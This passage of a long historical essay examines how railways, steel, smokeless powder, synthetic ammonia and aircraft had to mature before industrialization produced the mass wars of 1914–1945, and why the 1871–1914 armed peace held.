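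The American Civil War of 1861–1865 depended much more on industry. Around 3 million men served, out of a population of 31 million, and the Union moved and fed its armies by rail, directed them by telegraph and armed them with factory-made rifles. Ironclad warships fought each other for the first time. Counting to 1861 gives a delay of 92 years from Watt, 31 from the first intercity railway, and 36 from the year the United States reached England's 1778 level of output. The war killed far fewer people than the world wars, partly because the country had a small population and partly because the armies had almost no machine guns and no high explosive. It is probably the right endpoint for anyone who defines the catastrophe by how a war was fought rather than by tens of millions of deaths.

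The War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870), in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, is the extreme case by share of population lost. Paraguay may have lost more than half its people, though some historians put the loss far lower because they distrust the pre-war counts. Paraguay had an iron foundry, an arsenal run with British engineers and a short railway, while Brazil sent ironclads up the rivers. These mattered in particular battles, but disease and hunger caused most Paraguayan deaths. By the end, Paraguay's government was conscripting boys. The country came close to total war with very little industry, and the number of deaths was in the hundreds of thousands.

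No war before 1914 both relied on industry and killed tens of millions of people, so the delay is 145 years only if a war must meet both criteria.

### Morris's index of war-making capacity

Death tolls depend on population size, how long a war lasted and whether it happened at all. Morris has instead tried to estimate how much destruction armies were capable of during the last six thousand years, as part of an index that compares the development of East and West. He defines war-making capacity as the destructive power available to a society, meaning the number of fighters it can field, adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, how fast they can deploy, and how well they are defended and supplied. The West in 2000, in practice the United States, scores the maximum of 250.

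| Year | Western war-making capacity (points) | Western energy use (kilocalories per person per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.35 | 32,000 |
| 1800 | 0.5 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 5 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 250 | 230,000 |

War-making capacity rose by less than half in the eighteenth century, tenfold in the nineteenth and fiftyfold in the twentieth. Energy use per person grew about two and a half times in the nineteenth century and again in the twentieth. Over the three centuries, energy use per person rose sevenfold and war-making capacity about 700-fold.

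Morris thinks that military power depends on energy and surges once a society uses about 100,000 kilocalories per person per day. The West was at 92,000 in 1900 and would have passed 100,000 a few years before the First World War if its energy use grew steadily. That timing would fit the delay, but very few societies have passed the threshold, so there is little to test the idea on. The comparison also uses total military power but average energy use per person. A state with twice as many people can field a larger army at the same energy use per person, and Western populations grew several times over in these centuries. Population growth therefore explains part of the gap between the two columns.

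Morris's military scores are mostly judgment. He started from concrete comparisons. For example, a British rifle of 1895 fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute and an American M16 fires 700 to 950, and artillery is commonly said to have become twenty times as powerful between 1900 and 2000. But he had no formula for combining these with aircraft, ships and logistics. He calls his 50 to 1 ratio between the scores for 2000 and 1900 a "guesstimate", and thinks 100 to 1 is just as plausible. In one place he describes the twentieth-century rise as twentyfold, though his scores rise fiftyfold. He says his score for 1800 could be far off. He is much surer of his energy estimates, and thinks that even the one for 1700 is probably within 10% of the truth.

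Errors in the early military scores matter little to Morris's overall index, because the scores are so small that doubling them barely changes it. They matter more for dating the delay. Still, the order of events is the same under all of his alternative scores. Halving the score for 1900 and cutting the score for 1800 to 0.13 makes the rise about nineteenfold in the nineteenth century and a hundredfold in the twentieth, so the growth is even later and steeper. Under every version, steam had added almost nothing to military power in the first thirty years after Watt's patent.

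Morris gives no score between 1900 and 2000, so the index doesn't show when in the twentieth century the rise came, and it can't be used to distinguish the armies of 1914 from those of 1945. Much of the increase came after both world wars, with nuclear weapons, jet aircraft and guided missiles. The West's military capacity in 2000 was many times greater than anything it had used in the wars that mark the end of the delay.

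### The worst war so far

People chose 1914 and 1939 as endpoints because they already knew that those wars were the worst. This makes a long delay likely whatever effect the technology had. If industrialization had no effect on how deadly wars are, and the worst war since 1769 was equally likely to begin in any year up to 2026, the delay would average about 128 years. It would be 145 years or more 44% of the time, and 170 or more about a third of the time. We might therefore see a delay this long even if industrialization had not become more dangerous over time.

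Industry made wars more destructive, but the evidence for this comes from how the wars were fought and supplied, as with the railways and shell factories of 1914. The 145-year delay adds hardly anything to that evidence. One long delay, measured to an endpoint that people picked in hindsight, cannot establish that dangerous technologies usually take a long time to cause their greatest harm.

The record is also unfinished. Someone measuring the delay in 1870 might have picked the American Civil War and arrived at 92 years. The answer would have been 145 years in 1920 and 170 in 1950. With the start date fixed, the delay grows with every new worst war and can shrink only if the definition changes. Statisticians call such data censored because observation stops before anyone knows the final value. If a worse war began in 2050, historians might describe 1914–1945 as an early warning, and the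 delay from Watt's patent would become 281 years.

The means for such a war have existed for decades. Morris notes that the US Eighth Air Force dropped the equivalent of 700,000 tons of TNT on Germany between 1942 and 1945. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb yielding at least 50 million tons, about seventy times as much. By the 1970s it had deployed 255 missiles of a type that could carry a 25-million-ton warhead. If we again assume, artificially, that every year is equally dangerous, there is a 28% chance that the next hundred years will contain a worse war than any since 1769. The real chance may be much lower because of nuclear deterrence, or higher because of the weapons themselves. Eighty-one years without a third world war is too short a period to tell which.

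It is debatable whether a nuclear war would count towards the delay between industrialization and its deadliest wars. Enriching uranium and building missiles require an industrial economy, so one could trace the war back to Watt's steam engine. One could equally treat nuclear weapons as a separate technology that began with the discovery of fission in 1938, which would leave the figure for industrialization unchanged. A war fought largely with AI would raise the same problem, because historians could classify it as a very late result of industrialization or an early result of AI.

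## What had to mature first: railways, chemistry and aircraft

For most of the 145 years between Watt's patent and 1914, no country could have fought the First World War. In the week before the Battle of the Somme opened on 1 July 1916, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells at the German lines. Trains had brought the shells, along with food for several hundred thousand men and fodder for their horses. Machine tools had cut the shells and fuses to a close fit, and the explosive came from chemical works of a kind that hardly existed before the 1880s. Generals miles to the rear gave orders by telephone.

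In 1800 Britain had the most advanced industry in the world, but it could do none of this. Its steelmakers worked in small batches, mostly for blades, springs and tools. Its gunners loaded iron and bronze guns with black powder, and a message went overland no faster than a horse, except along a few chains of signal stations. To fight the war of 1916, people first had to make steam power cheap, use it to run railways, learn to make steel by the ton and replace black powder. Germany also had to find a new source of nitrogen. Most of these steps took decades, and several depended on earlier ones.

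### Steam before 1830

Steam power was scarce in 1800. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004), all the steam engines in Britain supplied about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, while water wheels supplied 120,000. Steam matched water power only in 1830, at 165,000 horsepower each, and reached 9.7 million by 1907. By 1915, a single British battleship, the *Queen Elizabeth*, had engines of more than 50,000 horsepower.

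Crafts estimated steam's effect on the economy using growth accounting, which divides the growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam could raise output per worker if employers gave each worker more steam power or if engineers made that power cheaper. Crafts measured the effect of extra power by multiplying steam equipment's share of national income by the growth rate of steam power per worker. For the effect of cheaper power, he calculated how much users saved because a horsepower cost less than before, expressed the saving as a share of GDP, and spread it over the years of the period.

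By Crafts's figures, factory and mine engines earned 2.2% of national income between 1870 and 1910, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. The extra power therefore added 2.2% × 3.9%, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is 0.05 points a year over forty years. Together the two effects added 0.14 points a year. He did similar calculations for railways and steamships.

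| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

*Percentage points added each year to growth in British output per worker.*

Steam contributed almost nothing for sixty years after Watt's patent. Its contribution then rose tenfold and peaked between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after the patent. Railways accounted for well over half of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870.

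Steam engines' heavy fuel use was the main reason for the wait. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, built high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills could not use them profitably until better boilers appeared in the 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850. The coal needed for the same output fell to 5 pounds by the middle of the century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth century. Ships gained even more than mills, because a ship has to carry its own coal. In 1870 a steamer could not make a profit on voyages longer than about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s steamers were trading between Britain and the Far East.

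Crafts leaves out indirect gains, such as those from larger factories and denser industrial towns. He thinks including them would probably strengthen his main result, that steam had its greatest effect after 1850, because these gains may well have been much larger then than before. A more serious limit here is that growth accounting measures what a technology does for the economy, and an invention can matter to an army long before it measurably raises national income. This probably didn't happen with steam on land, because steam could do little for an army until it ran on rails, and railways appear in Crafts's figures within twenty years of the first intercity line.

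### Feeding a million men

Before railways, most armies took their food from the country they marched through. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) describes this as a limit on army size, since a larger army exhausts the surrounding farmland sooner. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

Wagons could bring food from the rear, but only over short distances, because the horses ate part of the load. Suppose four horses pull a one-ton load 20 kilometres a day and each eats 10 kilograms a day. If the depot is 100 kilometres behind the army, the round trip takes ten days and the horses eat 400 kilograms of the load. Supplying a million men with one kilogram of food each per day would then require about 17,000 wagons and 67,000 horses constantly on the road. At 250 kilometres, the horses would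 eat the whole load. Three goods trains a day, each carrying about 350 tons, could deliver the same amount of food over almost any distance.

Armies first made major use of railways in 1859, when France fought Austria in northern Italy. To measure the effect of railways, Onorato and colleagues collected figures on the forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used only years when a power was at war, which gave them 443 observations.

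| Century | Average force in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armed forces grew in every century, but so did populations, and the share of people under arms hardly changed for three hundred years. It then doubled in the twentieth century. These averages include small wars, so they understate the share mobilized in the largest ones. At the height of the First World War, France had more than 15% of its population in uniform.

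Onorato and colleagues then tested whether army sizes shifted after 1789 (the French Revolution), 1859 (railways) and 1970 (the arrival of effective cruise missiles). They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries such as Russia and the Netherlands would not distort the result. They found no detectable change after 1789. After 1859, forces were on average about two million larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, forces shrank by about 1.2 million and the share fell by roughly two points. They suggest that accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful.

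Many things changed around 1859, so they also added the length of each country's railways to the calculation. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of track went with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. Allowing for track shrank the 1859 jump from two million men to about 220,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But more than half of the 1859 jump in the share of the population under arms remained, and it was still statistically significant, so something other than railway length also contributed. In a wider sample of sixty countries since 1816, each additional 1,000 kilometres went with only 7,000 to 11,000 more troops.

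The link could also run the other way, if governments that wanted large armies built railways to move them. Onorato and colleagues respond by citing the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments under military threat often nationalized their railways but tended to build less new track afterwards. Germany and Russia are the most likely exceptions. Leaving both out weakens one of the results for the share of the population in the military, but most of the findings hold.

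They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which didn't need railways. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by more than 1,200%. This is weak evidence, because in 1813 Britain had no conscription and relied heavily on its fleet and its allies. The regressions can't prove that railways caused mass armies, but it is hard to see how else a state could have fed a million men in one place for four years.

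### The nation in arms

Many historians and political scientists think that mass war began with the French Revolution. In August 1793, with foreign armies threatening France, the revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, a call-up that in principle covered the entire nation. On this view, people will fight in great numbers and accept great losses once they regard the state as their own, and railways only enlarged a kind of war that politics had created.

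Wawro's *War, Technology, and Industrial Change, 1850–1914* (2012) credits Napoleon and his colleagues with general staff work, march tables, army divisions and mobile field artillery. The major armies had adopted all of these by the mid-nineteenth century. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, then took warfare into the industrial age.

The French figures partly support each side. France doubled its army without railways, from 364,000 men in 1747, its eighteenth-century peak before the Revolution, to 732,000 in 1794. The army reached 800,000 in 1812. But the population had grown too, and the share under arms rose only from about 1.7% to 2.7%. By 1797 that share had fallen back to 1.4%. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's at its peak.

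The *levée* was a short-lived emergency measure. Napoleon returned to an older form of conscription, in which a rich man could pay someone to serve in his place. Prussia introduced universal service in 1813, at least on paper, but Austria did so only in 1868 and Russia in 1874, when both had railways. France did not end its exemptions for favoured groups until 1905. Onorato and colleagues take this as a sign that railways made huge armies possible and that states then changed their laws to fill them.

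Their test for 1789 is weaker than it looks, however. It measures whether the great powers as a group fielded larger forces after the Revolution, but most of the years between 1789 and 1859 came after Napoleon's defeat, when conservative governments were back in power and had little wish to arm the people. Onorato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tried a more direct measure. They used literacy as a proxy for nationalism, because states teach national loyalty largely through schools. Literacy on its own had no clear link with army size, but in countries with long railways, higher literacy went with larger armies. The combined effect was positive in all four versions of the test and statistically significant in three.

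This pattern is consistent with the idea that nationalism made people willing to serve but did little to enlarge armies until railways could supply them. States that wanted big armies may also have paid for schools, which would produce the same pattern. If the first explanation is right, France had the politics for total war in 1793 but didn't have the transport until two generations later.

### Steel, powder and shells

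Railways could bring a million men to the front, but those men needed better weapons than Napoleon's soldiers had. The first improvement was steel. Bronze and cast-iron guns could burst or wear out quickly when fired with heavy charges, but steel in quantity was expensive until Bessemer's process of 1856 and the open-hearth furnaces of the 1860s. In the war of 1870–71, Prussia's breech-loading steel guns outranged France's bronze ones.

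Guns like these also depended on precision manufacture. The shell had to fit the grooves of the barrel, the breech had to seal against hot gas, and the fuse had to go off at the right moment. By the 1850s, American gunmakers had learned to machine metal parts uniformly enough to be interchangeable, and European arsenals bought their machines. The same methods later let factories produce shells by the million with newly hired workers, including hundreds of thousands of women in Britain, few of whom had machined metal before.

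Chemists then replaced black powder, which guns had used since the Middle Ages. It fouled the barrel and covered the battlefield in smoke. In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille produced a smokeless powder that was several times as powerful. Rifles could now shoot farther, and machine guns could fire longer without clogging. Within a few years armies began filling shells with picric acid, and later with TNT. Both shattered a shell into hundreds of fast fragments, whereas black powder had split it into a few large pieces.

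Guns still rolled backwards with every shot, and the crew had to push them back into place and aim again. The French 75-millimetre field gun of 1897 solved this with a hydraulic brake that absorbed the recoil and let the barrel slide back to its original position. Its crew could fire about fifteen aimed rounds a minute. In the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the historian Jeffrey Johnson calls this the key invention in modern artillery and notes that all the other powers soon had comparable guns.

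By this reckoning, a war like that of 1914 became possible around 1900, some 130 years after Watt's patent. Only the last fifteen years or so of the delay therefore need a political explanation, such as the run of crises that ended in war.

Older weapons, used in new quantities, did most of the killing that followed. According to Johnson, shell fragments caused about 70% of casualties. Rifles and machine guns caused most of the rest. Every army ran short of shells within months because none had planned for a long war. Angela Schwarz, in another 1914-1918-online article, reports that Germany raised its ammunition output by 1,300% in fourteen months. A general in 1900 could have listed the weapons of 1916 fairly accurately, apart from tanks, gas and aircraft, but would have had no experience using them on this scale.

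### Ammonia for explosives

All the new explosives required nitric acid, and most nitric acid was made from sodium nitrate mined in the deserts of Chile. Germany was the largest importer. According to Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, it used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in all forms in 1913, mainly as fertilizer, and 116,000 tons of this came from Chile. Germany lost its direct supply in December 1914, when the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands. By then the German army needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month.

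A substitute had only just become practical. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but its atoms are bound so tightly in pairs that they rarely react with anything. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber and his English assistant Robert Le Rossignol combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, using high pressure, heat and a metal catalyst. Their apparatus was less than a metre high, and Carl Bosch, an engineer and chemist at the dye company BASF, had to scale the process up for factory production.

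Haber's best catalyst was osmium, and BASF bought most of the world's supply, about 100 grams. The company's chemists ran more than two thousand tests before they settled on iron with small amounts of other substances. Hydrogen also seeped into the steel of the reaction vessels and made them brittle until they burst. Bosch solved this in 1911 with a double wall. The soft inner layer let the hydrogen escape without weakening the outer one. Production began at Oppau, on the Rhine, in September 1913, at twenty tons of ammonia a day. BASF's company history page *1914* gives the original purpose as feeding a growing population. That year the process supplied less than 2% of Germany's nitrogen.

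Turning ammonia into explosives took two more stages. Factories first burned the ammonia with air over a catalyst and dissolved the resulting gases in water to make nitric acid. They then combined the acid with substances from coal tar, such as toluene, the starting point for TNT. The usual catalyst was platinum, but most platinum came from Russia, now an enemy, so BASF's chemists developed a catalyst from iron and bismuth. BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in May 1915, less than six years after Haber's demonstration.

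By early 1917 Oppau was making close to 250 tons of ammonia a day. The government helped pay for a second plant at Leuna, in central Germany, beyond the reach of French bombers. Builders started work there in May 1916, and the first tank wagons of ammonia left eleven months later. Near the end of the war the two plants together made 650 tons a day, more than thirty times Oppau's initial rate. A year's production at that rate would have contained about 195,000 tons of nitrogen, well above what Germany had imported from Chile in 1913.

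Historians often say that this process kept Germany in the war. *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, in 1914-1918-online, repeats a view that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum, thinks that industry's ability to overcome such shortages added millions of casualties.

Travis's figures suggest that Haber and Bosch deserve only part of the credit. Germany also captured nitrogen by the cyanamide process, which used electric furnaces and was well established by 1914. German cyanamide production rose about twentyfold during the war, to a rate of nearly 600,000 tons a year. In 1918 the Hoechst company, which drew heavily on cyanamide as well as on ammonia from Oppau, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, while BASF made 140. Germany probably could not have kept fighting without synthetic nitrogen, but it might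 have managed without Oppau for the first years.

Germany's enemies needed neither process, because ships kept bringing them Chilean nitrate despite German submarines. Only a blockaded country, therefore, needed ammonia synthesis to fight a long industrial war. Schwarz notes that explosives took almost all the ammonia and left hardly any for fertilizer, when German civilians were already short of food.

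The dye industry also produced poison gas. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, partly to make up for its shortage of shells, and the other armies soon used gas too. Mustard gas followed in 1917. Gas killed about 90,000 people by the usual estimate, or roughly 1% of the military dead, and it did not break the stalemate.

### From the first flight to the bombing of cities

Orville Wright flew for twelve seconds on 17 December 1903, in an aeroplane with a 12-horsepower engine. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909. In 1911 an Italian pilot threw small bombs by hand at Ottoman troops in Libya. The armies of 1914 had at most a few hundred aircraft each and used them mainly to observe the enemy. These aircraft were fragile, with engines so weak that builders had to use wood and cloth.

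The war brought money and urgency to aircraft development. Schwarz reports that between 1914 and 1918 improved engines doubled the average speed of German aircraft to 200 kilometres an hour and raised their maximum altitude from 1,200 metres to 9,000. Both sides bombed cities from 1915, but pilots could not navigate or aim accurately, and the raids did little military damage. German raids killed about 1,500 people in Britain, fewer than could die in one bad day on the Somme. By the Armistice, Britain had a four-engined bomber able to reach Berlin with 1,400 kilograms of bombs, but it had not yet flown a raid.

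Mass bombing still needed stronger engines, metal airframes, radio navigation and much larger factories. Engineers developed most of these between the wars, often for airlines and air races. The factories came last, with US production of military aircraft rising from about 2,000 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944. The 1944 total was nearly half as many as all countries together had made during the First World War. The B-29 bombers that burned Japan's cities each had four 2,200-horsepower engines, which together produced more than 700 times the power of the Wrights' machine.

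The number of deaths rose with the number and size of the aircraft:

| Attack | People killed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| German raids on Britain, September 1940 to May 1941 | 43,000 |
| Hamburg, July 1943 | 37,000 |
| Tokyo, night of 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000–100,000 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | 110,000–210,000 |

Germany began bombing British cities thirty-seven years after the Wrights' first flight. Bombing probably killed between one and two million people worldwide in the Second World War, a small percentage of the total dead. Artillery, mortars and small arms again killed most of the soldiers who died in battle, and hunger, disease and massacre killed far more civilians than bombs did. The war could have killed tens of millions of people without bombers. Aircraft mattered more for nuclear weapons, because in 1945 an atomic bomb needed an aircraft to carry it.

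### Whether the intervals shrink

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that a uranium atom can split. American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years later. Fission seems to have gone from discovery to use in war much faster than steam power did.

| Technology | Starting date | First mass killing | Interval in years | Years from start to 1945 |
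|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1914 | 145 | 176 |
| Railways | First intercity line, 1830 | 1914 | 84 | 115 |
| Powered flight | Wright brothers, 1903 | 1940 | 37 | 42 |
| Ammonia synthesis | Haber's apparatus, 1909 | 1915 | 6 | 36 |
| Nuclear fission | Discovery, 1938 | 1945 | 7 | 7 |

It was almost inevitable that the intervals would shorten, from 145 years to six or seven, because the killing done with all five technologies took place in the two world wars, as the last column shows. A later start therefore automatically means a shorter interval, as it did for the countries that industrialized late. Fission could not have taken longer than seven years and still appeared in a table that stops in 1945. Extending the table to the present would loosen this limit but not remove it, because the record is still unfinished.

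Other examples would give a different pattern. Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated chlorine in 1774, five years after Watt's patent, and an army first used it as a weapon 141 years later. A German chemist first made TNT in 1863, 51 years before armies fired it in quantity. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and no country has used one in war in the 74 years since. Even among the original five, the railway's interval drops from 84 years to 31 if the American Civil War counts as mass killing.

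The starting dates are not comparable either. Watt patented an improvement to an engine that mines already used, while the date for fission is when it was discovered in a laboratory. Ammonia synthesis supplied one ingredient of the ammunition for guns that armies already had, rather than a new weapon.

That difference explains the intervals better than a general acceleration of history does. In 1769 steam power lacked nearly everything needed to supply a mass army, including rails, good boilers and cheap steel. When Haber synthesized ammonia, Germany already had acid works, a large dye industry and thousands of guns. Powered flight began six years before ammonia synthesis, but aircraft took far longer to kill on a large scale because the engines and light metals they needed did not yet exist. The American atomic bomb project could draw on power stations, chemical companies and a long-range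 bomber, and it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

Both of the short intervals also ended in wartime, when governments would spend almost any amount to save a few months. In peacetime, BASF might have gone on selling fertilizer for decades, and the atomic bomb might not have existed by 1945.

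## The armed peace of 1871 to 1914

No two of Europe's great powers fought each other in the 43 years between the Franco-Prussian War and August 1914. Historians call this period the armed peace because the same governments were building the largest armies Europe had ever had. For an observer in 1900 or 1913, it was the most recent and most encouraging part of the record. Its value as evidence depends on whether the powers could have fought a war like that of 1914 and chose not to, or did not yet have the means.

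### When the war became possible

The delay has two parts. The first ran from Watt's patent in 1769 until armies had the means to fight a war like the First World War, and the second ran from then until that war began in 1914. If armies gained those means with the French quick-firing field gun of 1897, the first part lasted 128 years and the second 17.

By then Europe also had the rifles, railways and conscript armies. Jean de Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway president, published a six-volume study of modern war in Russian in 1898. In the volume that appeared in English, *The Future of War in Its Technical, Economic and Political Relations* (1899), he calculated that the alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy would mobilize 5.1 million men, and the rival alliance of France and Russia 5.3 million. The German armies in France in 1870–71 had numbered no more than half a million. Bloch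 thought the turning point was the magazine rifle, which holds several cartridges, so a soldier can fire repeatedly without reloading. With smokeless powder, soldiers could also shoot from a mile away without revealing where they were.

A historian could defend an earlier date. In 1877 Ottoman troops behind improvised earthworks at Plevna, in Bulgaria, held up a Russian army for five months, and in 1886 France adopted the first smokeless-powder rifle. The case for a later date is that trucks, tanks, aircraft and new oil-powered warships could not have done much in 1897. The military historian Dennis Showalter, writing for HistoryNet in 2017, calls oil the decisive raw material of the war by 1918 because it powered all of these. But the trench stalemate set in during the autumn of 1914, when armies had few trucks and aircraft and no tanks.

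Explosives are a better reason for choosing a later date, since Germany relied on Chilean nitrate until it could make synthetic ammonia in quantity. But this dependence would have mattered less in the 1890s, because only the British navy could have cut Germany off completely, and Britain had not yet sided with France and Russia.

| Capability date | What became available | Years from Watt's patent | Years to 1914 |
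|---|---|---|---|
| 1886 | Smokeless-powder magazine rifle | 117 | 28 |
| 1897 | Quick-firing field gun | 128 | 17 |
| 1913 | Factory production of synthetic ammonia | 144 | 1 |

Choosing any single year is somewhat arbitrary because weapons were changing so fast. Showalter counts five generations of standard British infantry rifle between 1871 and 1914, and says that France and Germany each replaced all their field artillery twice.

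Whichever of the three dates is used, more than four-fifths of the delay had passed before anyone could have fought a war like that of 1914. The absence of such a war during that time was therefore no evidence that governments would refrain once they could fight one. Only the rest of the delay, 28 years at most, tested whether they would.

### The crises that passed

The great powers came close to war at least four times in the last decade of the peace. In March 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and declared his support for Moroccan independence, hoping to stop France from taking control of Morocco and to separate France from Britain. Germany had an unusual military opportunity, because France's ally Russia was losing a war against Japan and facing revolution at home. But Germany settled for a conference, held at Algeciras in Spain in 1906, where most of the other powers sided with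 France.

In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which it had occupied since 1878. Serbia called up troops and looked to Russia for support. The following March, Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, whose army had not recovered from the war with Japan, gave way.

Another crisis over Morocco began in July 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir after French troops had marched inland. Britain publicly backed France and prepared its fleet. In November Germany agreed not to oppose a French protectorate over Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo. France established the protectorate in March 1912.

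The longest crisis, in the Balkans, began in October 1912, when Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire and quickly took most of its European territory. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, where Austria-Hungary was determined to deny Serbia a port. Austria-Hungary and Russia strengthened their forces near their common border that winter. Ambassadors meeting in London agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia from the sea, and the two powers stood down. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum to leave Albanian territory, and Serbia obeyed.

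Restraint partly explains the peace, above all Germany's decision not to attack France in 1905. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had made restraint a policy. In his February 1888 speech, *We Germans Fear God and Nothing Else in the World*, he called Germany a satiated nation that should stay out of dangerous conflicts, though he also wanted it very strong. But he left office in 1890, and his successors wanted colonies and a large navy.

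Generals usually credited the peace to deterrence. Helmuth von Moltke, who had commanded Prussia's armies in 1866 and 1870, told the German parliament in May 1890 that only the sword had kept the sword in its sheath, according to The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*. Deterrence fits the crisis of 1911, when British support for France made war riskier for Germany, better than the crisis of 1909, which ended when one side was too weak to fight.

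Deterrence could also become a motive for war, because a government that expects to lose a war in a few years may prefer to fight it now. In May 1914 Moltke's nephew, who by then held his uncle's old post, argued for war without delay because Germany's chances were getting worse. Sass, in *Moltke Calls for War Without Delay*, describes how military build-ups meant to keep the peace had the opposite effect, and gives Russia's Great Military Program, due to finish in 1917, as a leading example.

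The four crises may have ended peacefully by luck. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of general war, all four would still have passed peacefully about a third of the time. Each crisis also affected later ones. After its humiliation in 1909, Russia was less willing to abandon Serbia again, and Austria-Hungary learned in 1913 that Serbia would yield to an ultimatum. Both changes made war more likely in July 1914. Anyone who judged the danger by counting peaceful outcomes would have become more confident as the danger grew.

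Restraint, deterrence and luck probably mattered to different degrees in each crisis, and historians still disagree about the mix. Mokyr's view that technology did not lead to war is easier to defend for these years than for the century before, because governments now had the means to fight an industrial war and whether they did depended on their decisions.

### Why the peace seemed likely to last

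People who expected peace to last usually had a theory about why. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer distinguished militant societies, which rest on coercion, from industrial ones, which rest on voluntary exchange. The Online Library of Liberty reprinted his 1882 chapter on the future of society in *The Best of the OLL #55*. Its editor notes that when Spencer was writing, European societies seemed to be moving away from war and the coercive institutions it produces.

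Spencer believed that war would bring back militant institutions even in an industrial society, so the progress he hoped for depended on continued peace. He was wrong about where Europe was heading, since every great power on the Continent had both growing industry and a conscript army. By 1902 he was complaining that Britain itself was returning to barbarism.

Some inventors expected deadlier weapons to keep the peace. dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* collects several of their statements. Richard Gatling, who designed an early rapid-fire gun, thought that if one man could do the fighting of a hundred, countries would not need large armies. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1876 that he wanted to make something so destructive that war would become impossible. He later decided that stronger explosives would not be enough, because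 war also had to be as deadly for civilians at home as for soldiers at the front. Contrary to Gatling's hope, governments adopted machine guns and still raised larger armies.

The best-known book of this kind, *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910), argued that war could no longer make the winning country richer. Its author, the English journalist Norman Angell, is often misremembered as saying that war had become impossible. Modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which lose their value if a conqueror seizes property. The conqueror's own banks and merchants hold some of those contracts, so they would suffer too. If the conqueror leaves property alone, the conqueror's citizens gain nothing. Angell's example was Alsace, which Germany annexed in 1871 without any individual German acquiring any Alsatian property.

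He also used bond prices to show that military power did not bring prosperity. Belgian government bonds paying 3% traded at 96 and German ones at 82, which meant investors trusted the small country more.

When the First Balkan War broke out, critics claimed that events had refuted Angell. Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the navy, mocked people who said the danger of war had become an illusion. Angell (1912) replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* that the illusion was the benefit of war, not its likelihood, which depended on whether the parties to a dispute were wise or foolish. He repeated in a preface of October 1913 that he thought war futile, not impossible. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that the misreading has lasted.

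The First World War therefore did not prove Angell wrong, and the victors' debts and losses gave his economic argument some support. The Second World War weakened that argument, because Germany took a large share of occupied France's national income for four years. In practice, his case could reduce the danger of war only if governments believed it. His book had sold a great many copies by 1914, but the German, Austrian and Russian leaders who made the decisions that July were thinking mainly about security and prestige.

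### The warnings

In December 1887, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, predicted the coming war in his *Introduction to Borkheim*, written for a fellow socialist's pamphlet. He expected a world war fought by eight to ten million soldiers, which would do the damage of the Thirty Years' War in three or four years, over the whole continent, and bring famine, disease and bankruptcy. Crowns, he wrote, would roll in the gutter by the dozen. The war of 1914 lasted four years and three months, and by its end the Russian, German and Austrian emperors had lost their thrones, along with more than twenty lesser German monarchs. More than 60 million men served over the whole war, far more than Engels had predicted.

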